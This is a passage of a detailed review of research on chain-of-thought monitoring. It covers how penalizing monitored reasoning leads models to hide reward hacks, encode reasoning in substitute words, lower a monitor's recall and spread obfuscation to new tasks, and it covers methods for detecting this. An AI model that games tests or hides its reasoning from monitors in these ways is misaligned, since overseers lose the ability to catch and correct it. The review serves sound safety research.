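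Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results at λ = 1 and below to a penalty too small to make cheating worse than failing honestly. With λ = 0.5, a cheat that passes and gets the maximum monitor score still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. With λ = 1, the two tie, as they did under OpenAI's reward. Despite the tie, continued training at λ = 1 reduced cheating to zero with their monitor, but cheating ended at 51% with a different activation monitor.

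A heavy penalty did not stop cheating when the monitor was weaker. In another run with λ = 10, the monitor judged the code by its words and symbols. Before the model adapted, the monitor ranked cheats as more suspicious than honest solutions 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, so it usually ranked cheats as *less* suspicious. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training, now mostly without code comments. No value of λ can help in this case, because the penalty falls more heavily on honest work than on cheating.

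Moderate penalties can work when hiding isn't possible. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with editable files that defined and checked the answer. A program could detect every hack. In a model that had already learned to hack, penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought the hacking rate below 20%. Larger penalties reduced it more, and honest performance recovered. Even with the largest penalty, a successful hack still earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. So penalties don't always need to make caught cheating worse than honest failure. That was probably less important here because the model could learn to solve many of the puzzles.

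The objection has some merit, because OpenAI's reward probably encouraged more cheating than a harsher one would have, and gave the model more chances to find ways to cheat without saying so. But these later experiments penalized code, files or activations, so they don't show what a larger penalty on the chain of thought would have done. OpenAI's monitor is more like the word-based detector than the activation monitor, because it read only text that the model could change without changing the hack.

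### What a heavy penalty costs

Every monitor flags some honest work, and a larger λ increases the penalty for each false alarm. With a 3% false-alarm rate, honest work in the example has a negative expected reward once λ exceeds about 6.7. A blank answer that the monitor never flags earns 0, so training would then favor blank answers over honest attempts.

Unspoken cheating earns more reward than honest work when λ is below 35, and a blank answer earns more than honest work when λ is above 6.7. If the model can give blank answers and the monitor never flags them, no value of λ gives honest work the highest reward. Fewer false alarms would change this. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of honest attempts, honest work would earn more reward than either alternative at any λ between about 14 and 200.

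Training produced useless answers in some of the runs by Wong and colleagues. They varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for correct code, and compared a fixed penalty for monitor scores above a threshold with a "progressive" penalty proportional to the score. When the progressive penalty was weighted at twice the reward, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem, commonly short, valid pieces of code such as a program that printed "Hello, world!". In a typical collapse, the monitor was penalizing most attempts at a task, nearly always by mistake, and a few useless answers that avoided the penalty earned more reward than the penalized attempts.

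When penalties were light, the model learned the hack without first needing to evade the monitor. Across settings, penalties that were larger relative to the rest of the reward were associated with fewer runs that hacked or collapsed and, more weakly, with larger shifts in the model's activations that lowered the monitor's score.

False alarms can train a model to evade a monitor even if the model never cheats. In one run, a very sensitive activation monitor initially flagged about 60% of attempts, all of them honest. The model never hacked, but its activations gradually changed until the flags almost disappeared. When Wong and colleagues then tested the same monitor on examples of hacking, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. The penalty appeared to have worked, but it left the monitor much less able to catch any later hacking.

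A developer can avoid negative rewards by dropping flagged attempts from training. With activation monitors, this prevented the shift in activations, but models still found hacks that the monitor had missed from the start. With judges that read the answers, dropping flagged attempts did not help. Models still hacked in four of ten runs even when perfect labels were used to drop every true hack. Those labels did not count an attempt as a hack if the model overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, or if the overwrite failed. These attempts stayed in the training data, and no hack was penalized, so training never discouraged overwriting the tests.

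### When hiding is most likely

Unspoken cheating does not always win. In the example with OpenAI's form of reward, changing any one of these numbers enough would put honest work ahead:

- **The hack is harder.** Unspoken cheating passes less than about 20% of the time instead of 90%, perhaps because the model can rarely carry out the hack without writing down a plan.
- **The honest task is easier.** Honest work passes more than about 88% of the time instead of 20%.
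- **The monitor has better recall.** It flags more than about 78% of unspoken cheating instead of 5%.

Training favors hidden cheating when the hack is easy, the honest task is hard, the monitor misses some cheating, and the model explores enough to find a way to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Wong and colleagues directly tested whether the difficulty of the honest task affects hacking. On their standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, every run without a monitor ended in hacking. When they mixed in easier problems, raising the initial solve rate to 49%, only 60% of runs ended in hacking, and it began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set barely changed the result, which suggests that the easier problems did more than delay hacking. However, in a biography-writing task with an activation monitor, easier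 examples made hacking slightly worse, so the effect may not be general.

Khalifa and colleagues give the clearest evidence that early exposure to hacks matters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. They then took models that had not learned to hack, trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, two of these models hacked in more than 96% of cases. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the training data for one of those two, its hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. In smaller models trained on a fixed number of examples, a higher share of cheating examples generally made hacking start earlier. These hacks were overt, so the experiment shows how a model comes to try cheating, which it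 must do before it can learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

The lie-detector experiment links exploration to evasion more directly. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO, in which the model generates its own answers and learns which ones score well, with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. At realistic levels of detector recall, the lying rate stayed below 25% with DPO, even where it exceeded 85% with GRPO. They also varied a standard term in the GRPO objective that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior. With recall around 70%, strengthening this term brought lying close to zero, and weakening it led to about 90% undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed a template that opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

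Limiting exploration also makes it harder for reinforcement learning to find better honest solutions. Cundy and Gleave note that training for reasoning models uses weaker and weaker versions of the term that kept the rate of lying low in their experiment, and they doubt that the strength they needed would be practical for frontier models.

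## Is the model hiding its intent, and how could a developer tell?

Training can favor unspoken cheating even if the model never plans to conceal anything. OpenAI describes its penalized model as hiding its intent, but at least three different things could be happening. The written reasoning might mislead the monitor by making the attempt look honest. It might omit a decision the model made elsewhere in its computation. Or the hack might be simple enough to need no written reasoning.

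A more capable monitor may detect that the text is misleading, but no monitor can recover a decision that left no trace in the text.

### What counts as obfuscation

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues define their terms more strictly than in the main text, each with respect to one property of the model's output, such as whether an attempt involves cheating. Reasoning is *faithful* if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. It is *legible*, or plausible, if the monitor judges that the reasoning gives it useful information. It is *obfuscating* if it misleads the monitor, so that the monitor predicts the property worse than random guessing would.

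Their example is a model that judges Sally the better candidate for a job but recommends Tim because it does not want to hire women. If it writes its real reason in French and the monitor reads only English, the reasoning is faithful but not legible to that monitor. If it spells that reason in the first letters of its sentences while the plain text gives an innocent one, the reasoning is both faithful and obfuscating.

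By this standard, near-zero recall alone does not make reasoning obfuscating. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of honest attempts. If it also flags 3% of cheats, it performs exactly at chance. The reasoning misleads the monitor only if it flags a smaller share of cheats than of honest attempts, say 1%. The reasoning in the HACKTRACE experiments does meet this standard for the word-based detector, which came to rank cheats as less suspicious than honest code. The paper's headline phrase, "obfuscated reward hacking", also covers a model whose reasoning has merely stopped being informative.

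The LessWrong dispute over OpenAI's published sample was about the same distinction. One reader initially suspected a hidden code, partly because of the odd word "depurate". The word may just be a slip between languages, since Spanish-speaking programmers use *depurar* for debugging. He later withdrew most of the claim, but still thought that the debugging was probably there for the monitor to see, and that the model had phrased the test edit vaguely because a plainer phrase would have triggered a flag.

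The vague phrasing is easy to explain, since the penalty selects for wording that avoids flags. The sample doesn't show that the debugging was also meant to avoid them. The model could equally have made a real attempt at a diagnosis, then taken an easier way to pass.

Reasoning can also become misleading when training involves no monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the task, with no penalty on the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favored answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes writing three times as many words as allowed, while their reasoning mainly discussed staying within it. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others, and in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases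 such as "Output code".

Nothing in the training rewarded deceiving anyone, although the reasoning about word limits looks deceptive. In Yan and Hewitt's explanation, a model mostly reasons about the prompt's instructions but still learns to produce whatever earns reward.

In OpenAI's experiment, the baseline model stated its hacks openly, so the penalty did change what the model wrote. "Hiding" is a fair word for that effect, but the evidence doesn't establish that the model planned to deceive. It fits at least as well with the model leaving an easy hack out of its written reasoning.

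### When a hack needs written reasoning

According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when a task is hard enough that they have to write that reasoning down. The next question is which tasks require written reasoning.

On easy questions, a model has often settled on an answer before its written reasoning shows one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), by cutting the reasoning off and forcing an answer, and by asking a monitor whether the text so far had reached an answer. On MMLU, a benchmark of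 mainly recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and mostly improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed less, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could read the largest model's answer earliest on MMLU, which suggests that more capable models need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

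A difficult task doesn't guarantee informative reasoning either. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that "necessary" covers too many situations. A model may need written reasoning to solve the task but not to process the thing the monitor is looking for. In their medical example, a model might have to write out unit conversions for laboratory values and then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token of text. They distinguish four levels, which the last column here applies to coding hacks:

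| Level | What requires the written reasoning | A coding hack at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can edit the test without writing anything first |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must reason to understand the program, but can choose to edit the test in one step |
| 2 | Processing the property the monitor looks for | A leaning toward the easy route subtly biases the whole diagnosis |
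| 3.m | At least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to that property | The model must plan several steps to decompile a reference solution |

To test level 1, Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses. They kept only cases where the model, forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time, so the reasoning could not be justifying an answer the model already had. They deleted one fact about the patient and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. By that measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact openly.

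The researchers also tested whether these facts affected the answer through the reasoning or separately from it. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point after which its answer, if it was forced to give one, stopped changing. They then added the sex to the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. If sex had acted separately, the answer should have shifted about as much as it did when the model knew the sex from the start. It shifted only 7% as much, and the equivalent figure for the thyroxine entry was 14%. So the facts seem to have shaped the reasoning without appearing in it as reasons, which puts these failures at level 2.

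Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at level 3.m when m is large enough and the reasoning itself is not under pressure, but they did not test this. They also studied only harmless cases, in models of at most 31 billion parameters, and a slight bias in a diagnosis is easier to leave out of the reasoning than a plan to cheat. Still, their result weakens the inference that a model will reason honestly because its task is hard. Whether the reasoning reveals a hack depends on how much written work the hack itself needs. For example, a model may write pages to understand a bug and then edit the test without writing anything about the edit.

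### Why fewer flags prove little

During training, the number a developer sees most easily is the flag rate. Let c be the share of attempts that cheat, r the monitor's recall and a the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake. The share of all attempts it flags is

f = c·r + (1 − c)·a

Without false alarms, c is simply f divided by r. Here is how much cheating fits a flag rate of 2%:

| Monitor's recall | Cheating, with no false alarms | Cheating, with a 1% false-alarm rate |
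|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 25% |

A monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate will flag about 2% of episodes even if the model never cheats. If its recall has also fallen to 2%, it will flag about the same share no matter how often the model cheats.

A developer who measured the monitor's recall at 95% before training can't assume it is still 95% afterward, because penalizing the reasoning that the monitor flags rewards the model for lowering recall. The developer needs to estimate recall again, using cheats that were found without the monitor.

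A developer can inspect a random sample of the attempts that the monitor passed to tell whether cheating is rare or the monitor is missing it. If the model cheats in 40% of attempts and the monitor catches 5% of those cheats, about 39% of the unflagged attempts are cheats, and a sample of ten would contain at least one with a probability above 99%. If the model cheats in 2.1% of attempts and the monitor catches 95% of those cheats, that probability is about 1%. Ten careful inspections could therefore distinguish the two cases, provided that the inspector can recognize a cheat from the code. An edited test is easy to recognize, but a subtle flaw in a large program may be exactly what the developer needed the model's reasoning to find.

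### Planting tasks with a known hack

A program can check for hacking if the developer builds the loophole. In OpenAI's penalty experiment, a program undid the model's changes to the tests and reran the original tests. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, leaked the correct answers to math problems into the prompt, disguised as problem numbers, and then checked whether the model failed when the leaked answer was wrong. Yan and Hewitt scored every output with both the flawed reward and a reward that matched the instructions, and counted the output as a hack if the flawed reward was higher.

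Planted tasks measure recall most directly, because the developer knows which attempts cheated regardless of what the reasoning contains. If the monitor catches all of 100 independent cheats, its true miss rate for that hack is probably below about 3%. If it catches only three, the reasoning has mostly stopped revealing that hack.

The estimate applies only to the kind of hack the developer planted. Such hacks tend to be simple and easy to leave out of the reasoning, so the test may underestimate recall for hacks that take planning. It may also overestimate recall for hacks that nobody has imagined. If the model never uses a planted hack, the developer can't estimate recall, because there are no hacks to count.

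A model might also behave differently if it recognizes that a task is artificial. During the frontier run, Baker and colleagues used another monitor to check for signs that the model knew it was in training. The monitor flagged only a few hundred samples, most of them by mistake, though in a few the model guessed that a task's odd structure was due to training. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence again comes from reading the model's reasoning.

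### Trying a monitor that training never used

A penalized model may have learned to satisfy one particular monitor. A developer can check for this by giving the same reasoning to a monitor that was not used in training. If the new monitor detects the cheating, the reasoning contained evidence of it that the old monitor could not recognize. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the reasoning was faithful but illegible to the old monitor.

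A developer learns much less when every available monitor misses the cheating, because the reasoning may lack the necessary information or the monitors may lack the skill to find it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates these cases formally. Monitoring can succeed only if the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt, is above zero. This means the reasoning must provide information about the output beyond what the prompt provides. Otherwise, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading it. A real monitor may still perform worse than an ideal one when the information is present.

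Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that missing information was the larger problem in their models. When they replaced gpt-4.1-mini with the more capable gpt-5.6-luna as the monitor, their two monitorability scores rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The better monitor helped when the reasoning contained a draft of the program, because it could check the draft for errors. It didn't help in a task where models learned to favor answers written by Gemini, because their reasoning rarely mentioned who wrote each answer.

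### Comparing monitors with and without the reasoning

Developers can also compare two copies of the same monitor, one that reads only the model's actions and one that reads its reasoning too, as OpenAI did in the frontier run. If the full monitor's recall falls to the level of the actions-only monitor, the reasoning is no longer helping it detect reward hacking. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* includes a third monitor that reads only the reasoning, which helps show whether the useful information is in the reasoning, the actions or both.

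The gap can also narrow without the model hiding its intent, because the model may have switched to cruder hacks that the actions-only monitor catches more easily. The developer should look at both recall figures as well as their difference. Measuring recall requires known cheats, so this check works best on planted tasks.

In ordinary training, a developer can at least count the attempts that are flagged by the monitor that reads the model's reasoning but not by the one that sees only its actions, and have people confirm some of them. If that count falls to zero while the actions-only monitor keeps finding new hacks, the reasoning has probably stopped being informative. If both counts fall, the developer can't tell whether the model is hacking less or hiding it better.

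### Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

If a model can hack just as well without its written reasoning, it wasn't using that text to work out the hack. Wang and colleagues built a detector called TRACE on this idea. They cut a model's reasoning off at various points, force an answer at each cut, and plot the average reward against the share of reasoning the model has used. The TRACE score is the area under that curve. A model that earns no reward until it has done 90% of its reasoning scores about 0.1, and one that earns the full reward after 10% scores about 0.9. They treat a score as a sign of hacking if it is higher than the model's average before training.

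One test used a small Qwen model trained on math problems with leaked answers. The detection method TRACE reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is best) near 1.0, while a much larger monitor reading the model's reasoning leveled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

The method also caught a hack that barely showed in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues counted any negative number as correct, and models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The full text was almost indistinguishable from honest work, but the models already gave negative answers when their reasoning was cut off early.

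TRACE relies on cheating taking less effort than honest work, so it could miss a laborious hack. It could also flag an honest answer to an easy question, since Boppana and colleagues found that models often have the answer to recall questions before they write much. A model that gets better at honest work during training might also cross the threshold, which is based on an earlier, weaker version of it. TRACE also needs some reasoning to truncate. When the smallest model in one coding setup stopped writing any reasoning, neither TRACE nor the monitor was useful.

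A model's reasoning can affect its answer without explaining it. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from models that had learned to exceed a word limit and gave it to models without that training. The reasoning didn't mention the goal of exceeding the limit, but it listed many topics to cover, which was enough to make the answers long. The models given this reasoning exceeded the limit about as often as when they were given reasoning that openly stated the goal.

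Conversely, Baker and colleagues point out that a model could finish its reasoning in its activations and then write an accurate account of it. Deleting that account wouldn't change the answer, even though a monitor could have learned all of the reasoning from it. They also imagine a model that splits its reasoning evenly between text and activations. Changing the text would change the answer, but the test wouldn't show how much of the reasoning was missing from the text. The section on the optimization horizon describes a label-swapping test on loan decisions that checks for reasoning that affects a decision through a hidden signal.

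### Reading the activations

Activations contain everything the model computes, so they may reveal a hack that the text omits. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend continued investment in activation monitoring. They note, however, that two models may represent the same concept in entirely different ways, whereas the word "elephant" means much the same in any model's reasoning. They add that researchers usually examine only selected layers and tokens, so they may miss the relevant information, just as they can when reading the text.

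In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations, and applied it to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Its F1 scores on these mixed versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in the Llama model, but grew toward the end in the Qwen model.

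The scores are weaker evidence than they look. The classifier learned to tell which version of the model produced the activations, not which individual answers were reward hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues then scored it against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, so the scores measure agreement with another fallible monitor. If the classifier caught a hack that GPT-4o missed, that would count as an error.

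A probe that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance results with a simple probe that reads one token at a time and good results with one that combines information across the whole text, although the answer was in the activations in both cases. A probe trained on known hacks may also miss a new kind. If the developer includes the probe's output in the reward, the model can learn to evade the probe, as the experiments with activation monitors in the previous section showed.

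A successful probe can show that the model's activations predicted a hack that the text left out. This helps rule out the possibility that the model was unaware of the hack, but it doesn't reveal intent, because it is less useful for distinguishing planned concealment from habit.

### Measuring monitorability

These checks look for trouble in a particular training run, but researchers have also built general measurements for comparing models. Several later studies use the approach from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of that paper's tests and describes three kinds. Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the reasoning reveals the change's influence. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps a task needs. Outcome-property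 tests check whether the reasoning predicts something about the final response. In all of them, the monitor reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer.

An intervention test has to allow for answers that the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model picks a certain option 60% of the time with a hint and 20% without it. At least

R = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 2/3

of the picks made with the hint are due to it, so the monitor earns full marks for recall if it detects the hint's influence in two thirds of them. If it detects it in 40%, its adjusted recall is 0.40 / (2/3) = 0.6. The score that Yan and Hewitt take from Guan and colleagues multiplies this by the geometric mean of two other rates: how often the monitor correctly stays silent when the hint is present but the model picks something else, and how often it does so when there is no hint. If both are 90%, the score is 0.6 ×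 0.9 = 0.54.

In Yan and Hewitt's own study the intervention is the flawed reward, and each model has a control version trained on the correct reward. These are their results with the stronger monitor:

| What the flawed reward favored | Hack rate, flawed reward | Hack rate, control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the word limit | 100% | 0% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Preferring Gemini's answers to Claude's | 93–100% | 0% | 0.01–0.04 |
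| Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 11–15% | 0.00–0.27 |

On average the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Contradicting the prompt wasn't essential to this. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on that task barely moved, from 0.21 to 0.19, although it rose for one of the three models. So reasoning can be uninformative about a hack even if no one has ever penalized it, and a low score by itself doesn't show that a penalty did the damage. A developer would need to compare the penalized model with an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty, as OpenAI did. (The next section describes the kinds of uninformative reasoning found in Qwen models.)

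*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that researchers using intervention scores generally cannot identify which individual outcomes the intervention caused. In the example, they know that the hint caused at least two thirds of the picks, but not which ones, so a monitor could flag the right number of answers but the wrong ones. Bürger and colleagues add that their version of the score doesn't count false alarms, so a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact in the prompt influenced it. Precise estimates also require a lot of computing, and their experiments took about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

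Google DeepMind's scores for legibility and coverage are much easier to compute, since another language model grades the reasoning from 0 to 4 on each. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reported that five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97% to almost 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. These figures are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's low scores because the DeepMind researchers graded only correct answers to hard problems, where the model probably needed the reasoning. They caution that their scores are no substitute for testing models that try to evade a monitor.

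A developer who relied on those two scores could miss obfuscated reward hacking. OpenAI's penalized model wrote debugging notes that a grader could easily follow, and replacing a line in a test file takes hardly any reasoning, so the notes would have little to cover.

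## Does it happen with other models, other tasks and penalties on the answer alone?

In OpenAI's penalty experiment, the model could carry out the hack without written reasoning. Some later researchers penalized reasoning that the model needed for its task, and others applied the penalty to new tasks or to the final answer. Almost all used small open models, most often from Alibaba's Qwen family.

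### Penalizing reasoning that the task needs

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, chose tasks on which written reasoning greatly improves accuracy. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty for using forbidden words in its reasoning. For two of the three tasks, the penalty was

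1 − e^(−kn)

where n counts the forbidden strings (those added to the list later count slightly less) and k sets how quickly the penalty grows. On a multiplication task k was 0.2, so one forbidden string cost about 0.18 and five cost about 0.63. The penalty could never exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer. On these two tasks, very short responses also lost 2 points, so the model could not gain by writing no reasoning at all.

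The model had no way to cheat on these tasks, and the monitor was a text search rather than a language model. The forbidden strings were words the model would normally use to solve the problem. The experiment therefore tested whether a model stops reasoning in a certain way when using the usual words for it lowers the reward.

In the successful runs, the model reasoned the same way in different words. Skaf and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B multiply two numbers. They banned one string for multiplication, then seven, then about 70, and each time the model found an expression that wasn't on the list. In another task, the same model tracked which side of a coin faced up after a series of flips. It reached 98% accuracy without using the usual words for the two sides.

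The researchers also checked that the model used the substitute words to work out the answer. They forced its reasoning on 320 coin problems to begin with one fixed substitute word, whatever the correct one was. Accuracy fell to 55–56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they forced the same opening without the substitute word, accuracy stayed at 98%. So the model was still working out the answer in its text, but the text search could no longer detect it.

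The third task tested generalization. GenPRM-7B, another small model, answered questions about what the characters in a story know and believe, and lost reward for writing certain characters' names in its reasoning. The test stories included names that never appeared in training. As training went on, the model wrote fewer names and more substitutes in both the training and test stories, and its accuracy stayed roughly the same. The researchers repeated this task with ten seeds (a seed sets the random choices in a training run).

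That is generalization from some names to other names. Skaf and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a model that learns to avoid one kind of word will also conceal reward hacking. The coin result was also hard to obtain, since only one of three runs converged within six hours.

A language model reading for meaning would probably recognize many of these substitutions. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) classifies the result as encoded reasoning, which is hard to read but isn't disguised as harmless text. In steganographic reasoning, by contrast, a model hides its actual calculation in text that looks harmless. Models were much worse at learning the steganographic kind, whether from examples in the prompt, by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning (further training on worked examples).

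Even when a hack requires a long written plan, a monitor that only looks for incriminating words may not suppress the hack, because the model can keep the plan and reword it.

### A close repeat of OpenAI's experiment

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues put a language model that reads the chain of thought into the reward, as OpenAI had. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and used another copy of it as the monitor, which saw the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer. Each of their three tasks had a loophole:

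- **Short Python programs.** The reward depended on two visible unit tests, so the model could write code that handled only those two cases. A third, hidden test showed whether the code was general.
- **Hard math problems.** The grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
- **Formal mathematics.** A coding version of the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The grader only checked that the statement compiled, so a trivial statement passed.

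The researchers made sure the model would find the loophole in the first two tasks. They fine-tuned it lightly on examples of test hacking before the Python task and gave it hints in the math prompt.

On the Python task, the penalized model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps. It then went back to hacking, but the monitor no longer flagged its reasoning. Events followed the same order in OpenAI's experiment, though the model here was much smaller and the results were averaged over three seeds. Three other models behaved similarly on this task, including one trained on the reasoning of a DeepSeek model.

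In the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even without a penalty, much as Yan and Hewitt found with their flawed rewards. Adding the penalty slowed the rise in hacking but also made the monitor less accurate. So the penalty increased hiding that outcome reward had already produced.

Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini score the final models' reasoning for coverage, on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier, but the scores did not reflect the damage. On the math task, the penalty raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 even though the monitor had become less accurate. The penalized model wrote reasoning that looked more complete and then gave an answer that exploited the loophole.

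### Hiding on tasks that carried no penalty

A developer might accept some loss of monitoring in one environment if the reasoning stayed informative everywhere else. Mitrani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (2026). They used four kinds of multiple-choice question, each with leaked information that the instructions told the model to ignore:

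| Task | Leaked information | Answer that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing score | A grader's scores for general-knowledge answers, which are wrong | The answer with the high score |
| Factual sycophancy | The user's opinion | The answer that agrees with the user |
| Code selection | A narrow set of tests | A faulty function that passes them |
| World-affecting reward | A benefit to the user from one option | The morally corrupt option |

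Each run trained on three of these tasks and 800 ordinary questions, and held out the fourth task for testing. The researchers rotated the held-out task and used four seeds. No run trained on medical questions in which the user states a dangerous false belief, but the researchers tested every model on these too.

A language model acting as overseer reduced the reward if the text it graded showed that the model being trained had used the leaked information. In some runs the overseer graded the chain of thought, and in others only a summary that the trained model wrote for the user afterward.

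When training penalized the chain of thought, the models used the leaked information almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the held-out task and the medical questions, so the models had learned to leave out their reason for an answer even on tasks where they had never been penalized for giving it.

This experiment could hardly have shown a penalty reducing cheating, because the task reward went to the answer that the leak favored. A model that followed its instructions and ignored the leak would usually have lost that reward. In the terms of the earlier worked example, honest work had almost no chance of passing, so the penalty could change what the model wrote but gave it little reason to change its answers.

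The plots also show the clearest of the four runs, so they establish that hiding can carry over to a new task but give little evidence of how often it does. In training, the leaked information always appeared inside the same formatting tags, so a model might have learned a rule about the tags instead of a general habit. Mitrani and colleagues therefore rewrote the held-out questions with the leak in ordinary prose. With Qwen3-8B, hiding still carried over when the held-out task was code selection or revealing score, though less strongly. It did not carry over to factual sycophancy, and the results for world-affecting reward diverged.

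All of these hacks are also easy, so the study doesn't show whether hiding would spread to hacks that take planning.

### Penalizing only the answer

As an alternative, OpenAI proposed supervising only the output, so that the grader never sees the chain of thought. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, published by Marks, Drori and colleagues in July 2025, reported that this does not fully protect the reasoning from obfuscation. They trained models in toy environments and penalized some property of the output, such as admitting to a form of cheating. The property then disappeared from the reasoning as well, even when it was relevant to completing the task.

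*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), a later paper by most of the same researchers, explains how a penalty can change text that the grader never reads. One way is through shared weights. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes an admission less likely in the answer may also make it less likely in the reasoning.

The other route exists because the model writes its answer after its reasoning. If a model has just written that it will use a leaked answer, it is more likely to admit this in its summary. Reasoning that omits the leak tends to precede a summary that also omits it, so training reinforces that reasoning.

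The basic update rule of reinforcement learning makes this easier to see. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and o the answer. Let T(o) be the task reward, P(o) the penalty on the answer, and b the average reward. One attempt moves the weights in the direction

[T(o) − P(o) − b] × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | z, x)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and ∇ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it. The penalty depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms in the second bracket, including the one that changes how likely the reasoning is.

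Suppose a model admits to cheating in its summary 80% of the time when its reasoning mentions the cheating, and 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. If each admission carries a penalty of 1 and the task reward is the same in both cases, the model receives 0.7 more reward on average when its reasoning leaves out the cheating, even though the grader never sees that reasoning.

The 2026 paper introduces a mitigation for each route. "Mind and face" training has separate models write the reasoning and the answer, so a change to the answer's style can't spread through shared weights. Reward targeting leaves the penalty out of the update for the reasoning:

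- for the reasoning: [T(o) − b₁] × ∇ log π(z | x)
- for the answer: [T(o) − P(o) − b₂] × ∇ log π(o | z, x)

In the example, frank and silent reasoning would now earn the same reward. Neither method addresses both routes. Training two separate models on the full reward would still reinforce reasoning that leads to clean summaries, and using reward targeting on a single model would still leave the weights shared.

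*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that, compared with regular training, the mitigations improve monitorability, task performance or both without making either worse. They may still have practical drawbacks. A developer who separates the weights has to train and run two models. With reward targeting, the model gets no credit for reasoning that helps it avoid a penalized answer, which could matter if the penalty is for something like a harmful instruction and the model needs to think about how to leave it out.

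Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, praised the 2025 note but cautioned that the hack probably takes little or no reasoning. He added that a model trained on a single task can learn heuristics that are very specific to that task.

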